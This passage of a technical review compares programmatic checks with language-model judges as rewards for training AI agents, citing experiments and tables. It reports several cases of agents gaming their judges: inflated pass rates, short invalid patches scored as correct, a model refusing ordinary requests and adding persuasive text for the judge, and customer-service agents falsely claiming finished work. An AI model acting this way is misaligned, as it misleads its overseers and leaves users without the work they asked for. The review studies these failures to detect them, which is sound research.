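| Battle of Flodden | Battle of Flodden, fought on 9 September 1513 | Yes | 0 | 0.55 |

Removing punctuation turns "07-17" into "0717", which shares no word with "July 17". Word overlap also scores the wrong battle higher than the right battle with its date, so GRPO would push the agent towards the wrong answer.

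For tool-calling agents, τ-bench, τ²-bench and AppWorld use programs that check the state of the database after the agent finishes. If a customer asks to add $100 to an account, the program checks that the balance rose by $100, whichever valid route the agent took. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that AppWorld's developers needed 14 months, about 100,000 lines of code and 1,800 unit tests to build their programs.

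Comparing the agent's tool calls with a reference list, as the benchmark API-Bank does, takes less work. Like patch similarity, this can deny credit for a valid alternative, such as looking up a customer by email address when the reference used the order number.

### Exact match and word overlap compared

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which string comparison trains a better search agent. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with exact match, cover exact match and word overlap in turn as the reward, then tested the agents on three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Word overlap gave the best results, with an average relative improvement over exact match of up to 52.6%.

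*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports the reverse, also with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent trained on exact match outscored the agent trained on word overlap on both measures. Training on word overlap was also less stable, and early in training it produced answers about 18% longer on average.

ZeroSearch dropped exact match because its model learned to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. But under the strict definition, an answer with even one extra word should earn no reward. A check that accepted any answer containing the reference would explain this, so researchers may be using the name "exact match" for different checks.

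The choice of program can therefore matter as much as the choice between a program and a judge. In the same set-up, a judge might beat exact match but not word overlap, or the reverse.

### Judges that have the reference answer

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the cleaner of the two comparisons that used a judge in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer questions by searching the live web and reading pages, for up to ten turns. In one arm, the reward was the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. In the other, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared the two answers and marked the agent's right or wrong. They ran each arm three times.

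A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks. The judge-trained agent did clearly better, but the paper shows the gap only as learning curves. The judge, a new training algorithm, better training questions and a way to recover from errors at test time together raised the success rate from 61.4% to 71.1%, so the judge accounts for some part of that 9.7-point gain.

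An inexpensive judge was enough. Flash-Lite agreed with the stronger model on 97.6% of verdicts, and replacing Flash-Lite with GPT-5 Nano made no clear difference. The 97.6% figure is much higher than the 85% to 90% agreement with people that judges reach on web trajectories, but it measures agreement between two models from the same family. Wan, Wang and colleagues also inspected 100 of the stronger model's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement.

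Reference answers can be wrong, and a judge that relies on them will then make the same mistake as a string comparison. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro screen their original training questions, and it rejected 62% as low quality.

The MMSearch-R1 experiment provides numbers for the reward alone. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on exact match or on GPT-4o's verdicts. The agent could make up to three tool calls per question. These are the shares of questions it answered correctly, in per cent:

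| Test set | Exact-match reward | GPT-4o reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 59.1 | 62.1 | +3.0 |
| InfoSeek | 57.1 | 59.1 | +2.0 |
| MMSearch | 55.6 | 61.9 | +6.3 |
| SimpleVQA | 58.1 | 59.8 | +1.7 |
| LiveVQA | 48.5 | 54.7 | +6.2 |
| Average | 55.7 | 59.5 | +3.8 |

The judge-trained agent scored higher on all five test sets, though its lead on MMSearch was only about 11 of 171 questions. The main weakness is that GPT-4o graded the tests with the same prompt it used to give the training reward, so the agent may have gained partly by learning GPT-4o's grading quirks.

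Because the judge had the reference answer, its quirks probably account for little of the gap. A more likely cause is that exact match withholds the reward from some correct answers, as in the rover example. Researchers already recognize this weakness in evaluation. *SearchGym* (2026), for instance, trains the agent on word overlap but uses a 72-billion-parameter judge to grade its test answers.

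### When a strict rule teaches a model to stop answering

A string comparison can harm training much more when the model can decline to answer without penalty. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO to admit when it doesn't know. A correct answer earned +1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1. A language model compared each answer with the reference in the main set-up, and a simple string comparison replaced it in an ablation.

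They report a truthfulness score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and the share of wrong answers. The other figures follow from those two. These are the results on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Rule-based verifier | about 0% | 3.6% | about 96% | −3.6 |
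| Language-model verifier | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The model trained on the rule almost stopped answering. Its hallucination rate looks excellent, but it got practically nothing right.

The rewards explain why. An accepted answer gets +1 and a rejected one gets −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the verifier accepts more than half of the model's answers. Before training, about 53% of the answers the model gave were correct. A rule that rejected one in ten correct answers would bring the accepted share below half, making abstaining the better choice on average.

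CRAG's reference answers make such rejections likely. One question asks how many times the singer Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, and the reference answer is a full sentence saying that she has been nominated but has never won. The model answered 0, which the language-model verifier accepted but any string comparison would have rejected.

The collapse probably required both a strict rule and the option to abstain without penalty. When Wei, Yang and colleagues used the language-model verifier and penalised "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer, abstentions nearly disappeared. In most search-agent training, abstaining and answering wrongly both score zero, so a strict rule leaves some correct answers unrewarded but doesn't make abstaining more attractive.

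This task is barely agentic, since the model didn't choose searches or call tools. The researchers collected up to 50 web pages for each question in advance, using the question as the search query, and the model read them and replied once. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how verifiers treat short answers, but weak evidence about training over many steps. It also covers only one model on one benchmark. The large gain with the language-model verifier doesn't seem to depend on one grader, since two other models gave the trained model truthfulness scores of 35.6 and 39.7.

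### Tracking a database that doesn't exist

Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, wanted to keep the final-state check without building the database behind it. In their method, language models play every part of the environment:

1. A scenario file sets out the customer's goal, the starting contents of the accounts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent.
2. One model plays the customer, and others play the tools.
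3. After each tool call, a state tracker reads the whole conversation so far and writes down what the database would now contain. It changes a field only if the tool reported success.
4. A judge compares the final state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

Like the judges in the search experiments, this judge has the expected result. But a model infers the state it compares, which adds a risk of error. Three people checked 50 of the tracker's updates and found 92% correct.

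The training results are modest evidence about rewards, because the researchers didn't use reinforcement learning. They collected conversations on 157 scenarios, kept those the judge accepted and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate them. These are the results on 51 held-out scenarios, with ten attempts at each:

| Source of the accepted conversations | Goals completed |
|---|---|
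| No further training | 65.6% |
| The model's own attempts | 67.1% |
| Attempts by Qwen3-235B | 70.9% |
| Attempts by GPT-5 | 77.3% |

Training the model on its own accepted attempts, the closest of these methods to reinforcement learning, raised its score by 1.5 points, or less than one scenario in 51. The larger gains came from imitating stronger models. No arm was trained on unfiltered conversations, so it is unclear how much the judge's filtering contributed.

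Chuang and colleagues report that their judges agreed with people more than 90% of the time, which seems to be an average over three kinds of verdict. The judge and two human experts all agreed in 82.7% of cases on whether the agent had completed the goal, which is the verdict that would serve as a reward. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the judge, all five agents they tested scored 5 to 12 points lower, though the model trained on GPT-5's conversations still beat its untrained version by 18 points.

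The study did not compare the tracked state with a real backend, so the method's error rate against an actual database is unknown. That error rate could matter a lot, since a fifth of the conversations that the best-informed judge in GAUGE accepted had failed the programmatic check. τ²-bench would allow a direct test because it already has a working database.

### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric divides the expected result into smaller claims that a judge can check one at a time. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* to train a customer-support agent for a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent uses 23 tools to work with more than 2,500 company records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets.

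Domain experts wrote the criteria for each task. One might require the reply to identify that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. After each attempt, a language model checks the agent's final response against the criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria met. An attempt that meets seven of eight earns 0.875 in training but would fail in evaluation, which requires all eight.

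The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, for one pass through 1,000 tasks, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. Because the same kind of judge supplied the reward and the pass rate, the results on outside benchmarks are more convincing:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
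| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | 91.5% | 93.5% |

τ²-bench checks the final database state, and Toolathlon checks the results of running the agent's work on 108 long tasks. The agent trained on neither, so it can't have gained there just by learning to please its judge.

Corecraft has no programmatic-reward arm, though many of its tasks could have supported one. Each attempt runs in its own container, which records changes to orders, tickets and stock, so a program could check whether the agent had processed a return. A judge that grades the final response might accept a false claim that it had. Mehta and colleagues leave for future work tests of which parts of their design produced the gains, including tests of simpler rubrics.

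### Judges that decide without an answer key

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that has neither a reference answer nor a rubric for the task. The agent searches a library of 50,011 tools, works out which calls depend on one another and runs independent calls in parallel. A 14-billion-parameter model simulates the tools' replies during training.

The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the task, the tool results and the agent's answer, then gives three verdicts:

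- **Quality:** whether the answer delivers everything the user asked for.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the tool results support the answer's claims.
- **Utility:** whether the tool results contain enough evidence for the task.

An answer that passes the judge's checks on quality, faithfulness and utility earns a reward of 1.5. One that fails any of them earns at most 0.5, and one with unsupported claims earns at most 0. On 100 trajectories labelled by people, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. If its errors were independent, all three verdicts would match only about 60% of the time.

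The judge supplies only part of the reward. Programs also score the format of each step, compare the agent's plan with a map of tool dependencies that language models built in advance, and count how many reference tools the agent found and used. If a task has its own programmatic evaluator, that evaluator replaces the judge. Yue and colleagues did not train an agent on programmatic rewards alone, so their experiment can't show what the judge added.

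Rewarding the process without checking the result can lower an agent's performance. In the study, the agent normally earns credit for a good plan only if its answer also earns a positive reward. When the researchers removed that condition, success on the ToolBench benchmark fell from 49.7% to 40.6%. The researchers explain that a plan can be perfectly consistent and still leave out a tool the task needs.

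The gains from training also differ across outcome measures. On ToolBench, where GPT-4.1 judges success, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's score from 31.9% to 49.7%. On API-Bank, where a program compares the agent's calls with reference calls, success rose from 20% to 24%, or two more tasks out of 50. The smaller gain may reflect API-Bank's difficulty more than the way success was judged, since none of the systems compared solved more than 24% of its tasks. The agent's API accuracy rose more, from 43.5% to 58.0%.

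Judging without a reference is even harder when the answer is a long report. In *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o had to pick the better of two long answers. It was right 54% of the time using its own knowledge and 63% of the time when it could look up facts with tools, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A 7-billion-parameter judge trained to use such tools reached 91%, but on pairs built the same way as its training data. In each pair, one model wrote both answers, the better one with a source document in view and the worse one without it, so the judge may have learned to spot that difference rather than to check facts in general. Hu, Shi and colleagues used the judge to select training examples for other models, not to reward an agent as it learned.

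## How good must a judge be to train an agent?

Judges of very different quality have trained useful agents. Yao and colleagues used a judge that ranked unfinished attempts only somewhat better than guessing, yet the agent it trained did about as well as one trained with tests. But when Yang and colleagues used an off-the-shelf Qwen3-VL-8B model as the judge, their web agent learned to exploit it.

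Most of the evidence suggests that the kind of errors a judge makes matters more than the number. This would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers that looked equally good had very different effects on training, which suggests that hidden differences in quality decide the outcome. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* that cheap judges with many errors can train strong models.

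### Equal at picking, unequal at training

Before building SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues trained two smaller verifiers, A and B, on 20,000 trajectories each. Researchers usually test a verifier by having an agent attempt each issue many times and submitting the attempt that the verifier scores highest. Choosing attempts with A raised the resolve rate by 4.7 points, and choosing with B raised it by 4.5. But when the verifiers supplied the rewards for training an agent, training with A went smoothly, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

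Two other measurements told them apart. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

Picking one attempt depends only on the top score, but GRPO uses every score. In this invented group, two of eight attempts solved the issue, and both verifiers give their top score to the same success:

| Attempt | Solved the issue? | Reliable verifier | Advantage | Unreliable verifier | Advantage |
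|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.86 | 0.9 | +1.46 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +1.52 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| 3 | No | 0.3 | −0.17 | 0.8 | +1.10 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | −0.51 | 0.7 | +0.73 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | −0.51 | 0.6 | +0.37 |
| 6 | No | 0.2 | −0.51 | 0.4 | −0.37 |
| 7 | No | 0.1 | −0.85 | 0.3 | −0.73 |
| 8 | No | 0.1 | −0.85 | 0.1 | −1.46 |

Either verifier would select attempt 1, a correct patch, for submission. But training with the unreliable verifier pushes the agent away from attempt 2, which was correct, and towards attempts 3, 4 and 5, which were wrong. The unreliable verifier correctly ranks only 7 of the 12 pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt, while the reliable verifier correctly ranks all 12.

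The case for calibration is weaker. Shum and colleagues show that if a verifier is perfectly calibrated, the average update equals the one the true results would give. But their derivation uses the raw score as the reward. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so halving all of a verifier's scores would make it badly calibrated without changing the advantages. Calibration should matter more in their hybrid reward, where the spread of the scores determines how much weight the verifier gets relative to the tests.

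Their other experiments confirm that good results from picking attempts can hide poor calibration. They trained verifiers on different mixtures of successes and failures and tested them on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. With two successes for every failure, the calibration error was 0.121 and the attempts they picked resolved 71.0% of issues. With four failures for every success, the error rose to 0.299, but the attempts they picked resolved 71.8%.

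A and B were also trained on different data, so the experiment can't show which property caused the collapse. A was trained on several models' attempts at issues from several collections, with two successes per failure. B was trained on attempts at issues from one collection, with four failures per success, and those attempts came from a different model than the agents it would later score. B may simply have been poor at judging unfamiliar attempts. The poorly calibrated verifier that did so much damage in the four-arm experiment was a third model, trained on even less data, so the cause of that damage is also unclear.

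### Cheap judges that trained well

Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges and selected 12. They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with these judges, using GRPO with groups of eight. Each medical, legal or financial question came with a rubric of weighted criteria, and the judge decided which criteria an answer met. None of the tasks was agentic, since the model answered in a single turn without tools.

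Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges. The researchers measured how well each cheaper judge agreed with them, then had the references grade the trained models. These are the results on the hard medical questions, where the highest possible score is 1:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the references (F1) | Score of the 8B model | Score of the 1.7B model |
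|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

A judge's agreement with the references is a useful guide to how well it trains a model mainly at the extremes. The judge with the lowest agreement trained the weakest model apart from the one Qwen3 8B trained, and the judge with the highest agreement tied for the best. Between these extremes, Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the references much less often than GPT-oss-20B did, but the 8B models they trained scored about the same.

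Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as judges, but training with one doubled a model's starting score, while training with the other halved it. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause of the drop.

They also calculated how much of the variation in final scores agreement could explain, after controlling for the trained model, the subject and the grading method. Without the Qwen3 8B judge, the choice of judge explained a further 25.5% of the variation, and a judge's accuracy alone accounted for about two-thirds of that. For the 8B model alone, with the Qwen3 8B judge included, the choice of judge explained a further 43.4%, and no measure of agreement accounted for more than a tenth of that. Agreement therefore predicted results fairly well except when a judge failed in a way that agreement did not measure.

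The economic argument for a cheaper judge is strong. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three subjects, 8B models trained with the Gemma judge scored an average of only 0.010 below the best result in each setting. But the researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, and they never trained a model with a reference judge. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Gemma is as good as Claude for training, or that anyone could have picked it beforehand.

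A bad judge hurt small models more. With LFM2 as the judge, the 8B model still improved a little, while the 1.7B model's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. None of the comparisons has controlled repeats with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

### When errors average out

Random errors are the easiest kind to survive. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, trained models on programming problems with unit tests as the reward, and flipped the tests' verdicts at random. These are the highest average test scores the models reached:

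| Correct programs rejected | 5% of wrong programs accepted | 30% accepted | 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The bottom-right score, 0.781, comes from verdicts no better than a coin toss, so it is roughly what the model reaches with no information about correctness. With 30% of verdicts wrong in each direction, the model reached 0.869, keeping about four-fifths of the gain from nearly clean verdicts. Each score is the peak of what is usually a single run, so small differences between neighbouring scores are probably noise.

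In the table, accepting half of the wrong programs gave 0.878 and rejecting half of the correct ones gave 0.896. This fits Lù and colleagues' preference for precision, but the gap is too small to show whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections.

A short calculation shows why training survives so much noise. If a judge rejects a share *a* of successes and accepts a share *b* of failures, a success earns 1 − a on average and a failure earns b. The difference is:

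average reward for a success − average reward for a failure = 1 − a − b

With both error rates at 30%, successes earn 0.4 more than failures on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect judge. Over many groups, the correct part of the updates grows in proportion to the number of groups, while random errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. Random noise therefore mostly slows training. When a + b equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and when it exceeds 1, failures earn more than successes on average.

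Rubrics make this even easier. Suppose a judge gets each criterion wrong 20% of the time, independently, and a rubric has 12 equally weighted criteria. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error in the total score then has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.4 for a single pass-or-fail verdict with the same error rate. The rubric experiments may therefore overstate how well training tolerates judge errors when an agent gets only one verdict for a hundred steps.

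### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same for every kind of attempt. Suppose instead that a judge accepts 80% of successes, 6% of ordinary failures and 90% of failures that end with a confident false claim of success. If one failure in twenty contains such a claim at first, the judge's overall false acceptance rate is only about 10%. But an agent that always fails and always makes the claim would receive an average reward of 0.9, more than the 0.8 it would receive by always succeeding. Training will eventually lead the agent to this behavior, and more groups make the problem worse because every update pushes the agent in the same direction.

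In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that had the correct answers. The model still learned to fool the judge, and its true score collapsed. As this happened, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, grew much larger.

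They argue that a judge's exploitable errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change such as unusual formatting turns a low reward into a high one. They add a penalty for large gradients, which steers training towards behaviour whose reward doesn't depend on such details. The penalty prevented the collapse in this experiment. It may not help with a judge that reliably mistakes a full shopping cart for a purchase, because that error is broad, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover broad errors.

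A larger experiment tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a 120-billion-parameter reference model. Some judges scored directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first, and most of these had learned from the reference model's own reasoning. The researchers then trained chat models with each judge for up to 1,200 steps and had the reference model grade the results.

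Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly, given a rubric | 89.7 | Poor, with reward hacking |
| 8B, learned the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose throughout |
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Poor, with reward hacking |
| 8B, learned to reason by itself | 86.0 | Poor, with reward hacking |
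| 4B, learned the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose throughout |
| 4B, learned to reason by itself | 85.1 | Poor, with reward hacking |

Here too, a judge's agreement with the reference did not predict the outcome. Training with the judge that agreed most led to hacking, while training with a much smaller judge that agreed less appeared to succeed. Larger direct-scoring judges only delayed the hacking and allowed a higher peak before it.

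The reasoning judges' success was not real, though. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the model refused an ordinary request and added text designed to convince a judge that the refusal was correct. Changing the reference judge's prompt did not stop the model from fooling it. The tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged a separate benchmark by comparing pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 ranked the Llama model just below o3 and above Gemini 2.5.

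The experiment shows that a weak model can find an error that several judges share, and that even a stronger judge then misjudges which reward was better. It therefore can't show that reasoning judges train better models. The experiment used single chat replies, whereas for a repository agent, running the tests would have exposed a refusal immediately.

### Judges that give nearly everyone full marks

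A judge can also be useless without favouring bad behaviour. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write plans for programming problems. A second, frozen model turned each plan into code, and tests checked the code. Half of the reward came from the tests. The other half was a score for the plan's quality multiplied by how much more often the frozen model passed the tests with the plan than without it.

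When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supplied the quality score, it gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged plans (95.5%). A full mark multiplied the reward by 1, so the judge had almost no influence on which plans the training favoured. The resulting system solved 51.5% of problems, compared with 52.3% for training on tests alone and 54.9% with a reward model that had learned to separate good plans from flawed plans for the same problem. With the judge, the system solved about nine fewer of the 1,228 problems than with tests alone, so the judge probably neither helped nor harmed.

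The damage could be greater if a judge like this supplied the whole reward. If it gave full marks at random to 95.5% of attempts, all eight attempts in a group would tie about 69% of the time, leaving GRPO with no training signal from that group. In most of the other groups, a single attempt would fall short, and GRPO would give it an advantage of −2.65 whether it scored 0.9 or 0, so a trivial difference in score could cause a very large update.

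An accurate judge can also give scores that barely distinguish one answer from another. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set of answers, but late in training it gave nearly identical scores within each of the eight groups the researchers examined. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge kept more variation in its scores and trained the best model.

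*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures tied rewards in two ways. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs tie (54%), but the group isn't uniform, so the model can still learn from it.

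One study compared judges that mark each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10, on single answers to medical and scientific questions. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings, and training on them produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judge models, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts. Many of the gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Wan and colleagues found no benefit from a continuous score over pass or fail on their Impress tasks.

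Ties don't always mean the judge made a mistake, because a model that has mastered a task should get the same reward for all eight of its answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compared ways to learn from such groups. Adding plausible wrong answers to the group worked best, while changing only the reward statistics was less reliable.

### What to measure before training

Overall accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor basis for choosing a judge. It is better to test the judge on attempts by the agent it will train, taken from the start of training. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) used a language-model judge to train a simulated spacecraft to land on the left side of the landing area. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. Early in training, however, nearly every attempt crashed, so the judge had to compare crashes, and its agreement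 with the correct labels was only 0.60 to 0.69. The trained spacecraft learned to go left, but even with improved descriptions of its flights, it landed only 27% of the time. Under a hand-written reward that ignored the left-side rule, it landed 81% of the time.

The first number to calculate on those attempts is AUC within each task, averaged over tasks, because easy tasks can inflate a pooled AUC. The tie and uniformity rates should come next, since they can be computed from the judge's existing scores without human labels.

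If the reward is pass or fail, the judge's threshold also matters. Wan and colleagues compared SeekJudge with other judges across all possible thresholds. On AgentRewardBench, with its threshold set to accept as many failures as CUAJudge, SeekJudge would find 70% of successes, compared with CUAJudge's 54%. A comparison at one fixed threshold can make a better judge look worse because it is stricter.

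Errors also need to be sorted by the behaviour that triggers them. One simple check would be to add a confident claim of success to failed attempts and measure how much their scores rise. Testing whether a judge repeats its verdicts is less informative. In Plesner and colleagues' analysis, a judge's self-consistency explained almost none of the variation in final scores, presumably because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

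No test before training can find a behaviour that the agent hasn't learned yet. The Llama model in Liu and colleagues' experiment improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before its scores rose sharply, so a short trial run would have missed the problem. Checks have to continue during training, using the agent's latest attempts.

Having a second model rescore the agent's attempts is the easiest way to check a judge, but also the weakest. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 rescored 2,000 conversations by a trained caregiver agent, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Qwen judge used in training. This rules out quirks peculiar to the Qwen judge, but not errors that both models share. Checking a sample of attempts with a program or a human reader is better protection, even when these methods are too slow or expensive to supply the reward.

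## What do agents learn under a judge that they do not learn under a programmatic check?

Agents trained under a judge can learn to look successful without finishing the work, and researchers have observed this during training, though agents trained under programmatic checks learn bad habits too. Under a judge, agents can also learn requirements that nobody wrote into a program, but there is less evidence for this, and the clearest case involves a simulated spacecraft rather than a language model.

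### Scoring every attempt twice

The most direct way to see whether an agent is exploiting its judge is to also score its training attempts with a program whose verdicts don't affect the reward. Wan and colleagues did this with OSWorld's scripts. The judge's and scripts' pass rates should rise together if the agent is getting better at its tasks, but the judge's will rise faster if the agent is only getting better at earning the judge's approval.

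These are the changes over 75 training steps for agents that started from Qwen3-VL-8B, in percentage points and averaged over the three groups of tasks:

| Reward used in training | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate | Rise the scripts did not confirm | Judge minus scripts, start | Judge minus scripts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | | +16.0 | | | |
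| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

The CUAJudge run looks like reward hacking. At the start of training, CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points lower than the scripts', but by the end it was 17.7 points higher. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the shift must have come from changes in the agent. A test of CUAJudge on the untrained agent's attempts would have made the judge look cautious.

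OS-Themis had the smallest unconfirmed rise, but its agent did no better on new tasks than CUAJudge's agent. OS-Themis was much stricter than the scripts throughout, and its agent's pass rate on the scripts rose by only 5 points, compared with 16 for the agent trained on the scripts. Its agent was probably weak because OS-Themis rejected too much good work, not because it was easy to fool.

Some of the unconfirmed gains may be the scripts' mistakes. If SeekJudge was right about every new success, the scripts wrongly rejected about three in ten of them. That is plausible because the blind reviewer who re-examined disputed computer-use attempts usually agreed with the judge, although that judge was a Codex set-up, not SeekJudge. If CUAJudge was right about every new success, the scripts wrongly rejected about five in six, which is hard to believe. Human review of a sample of the disputed training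 attempts could show how much of the gap is real.

The comparison also favours SeekJudge somewhat. Before training the agents, Wan and colleagues fitted its trajectory score to about 1,000 of the untrained agents' attempts, using the scripts' verdicts as labels, so some of its agreement with the scripts comes from that fitting. A small gap between the two pass rates can also hide a good deal of exploitation, because a judge that wrongly accepts ten attempts and wrongly rejects ten others has the same pass rate as a perfect judge.

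Double scoring also works for tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), coding models earn their reward from a leaky test checker while a stricter checker scores the same programs only for auditing. The method needs a second, more trustworthy grader, so it can't directly monitor training on tasks that only a judge can grade. It can still test a judge on tasks that a script can grade, before anyone relies on that judge elsewhere.

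### An agent that stopped working on the problem

SWE-World's agent learned to give up early. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of the reward model that stood in for the tests, one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one that gave the verdict immediately. On real outcomes, reasoning first raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

With the reasoning version of the reward model, the agent's reward rose steadily and its attempts became slightly shorter. With the immediate version, the length of its attempts dropped sharply after about step 20. According to Sun and colleagues, the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model scored as correct.

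Real tests would have blocked this shortcut, because a patch that leaves the bug in place still fails the fail-to-pass tests. Random errors alone wouldn't explain the collapse. If the reward model had accepted bad patches equally often at every length, GRPO training would not have particularly favoured short ones, so the model presumably accepted bad patches more often when they were short. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had run the real tests on the same attempts, but their plot tracks only the predicted reward and the number of turns.

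Attempts can get shorter as an agent improves. The web agent that Yang and colleagues trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge cut its average number of steps from 14.0 to 8.9 while its success rate rose. It also diagnosed obstacles in more of its steps (23.7%, up from 14.2%) and summarised its progress in more of them (21.4%, up from 14.5%), as measured by searching its output for typical wording. These are probably good habits, but there was no matching agent trained on programmatic rewards, which might have produced the same habits.

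### Claiming success

A script that checks the state of a computer ignores the agent's account of its work, but a judge usually reads it. *OSReward* finds that judges of computer-use tasks rely more on the agent's text than on the screen, which gives the agent an incentive to exaggerate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that harder tasks take more effort to finish, while claiming to have finished them still takes little.

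Agents already often make false claims about what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 conversations by customer-service agents from eight model families and compared what each agent told the customer with the state of the environment. In the airline tasks, 45% of failures ended with the agent claiming to have done something it hadn't, and in the retail tasks 47% did. For example, an agent might report a refund that doesn't exist in the database.

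The figure was only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. That check may have discouraged or exposed false claims, though the tasks differ in other ways too. On AppWorld, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures where they explicitly reported a status. That number excludes agent designs that always report success.

Judges were poor at catching false claims of success. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none reached an AUC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones in the customer-service conversations, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language raised a judge's completion score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

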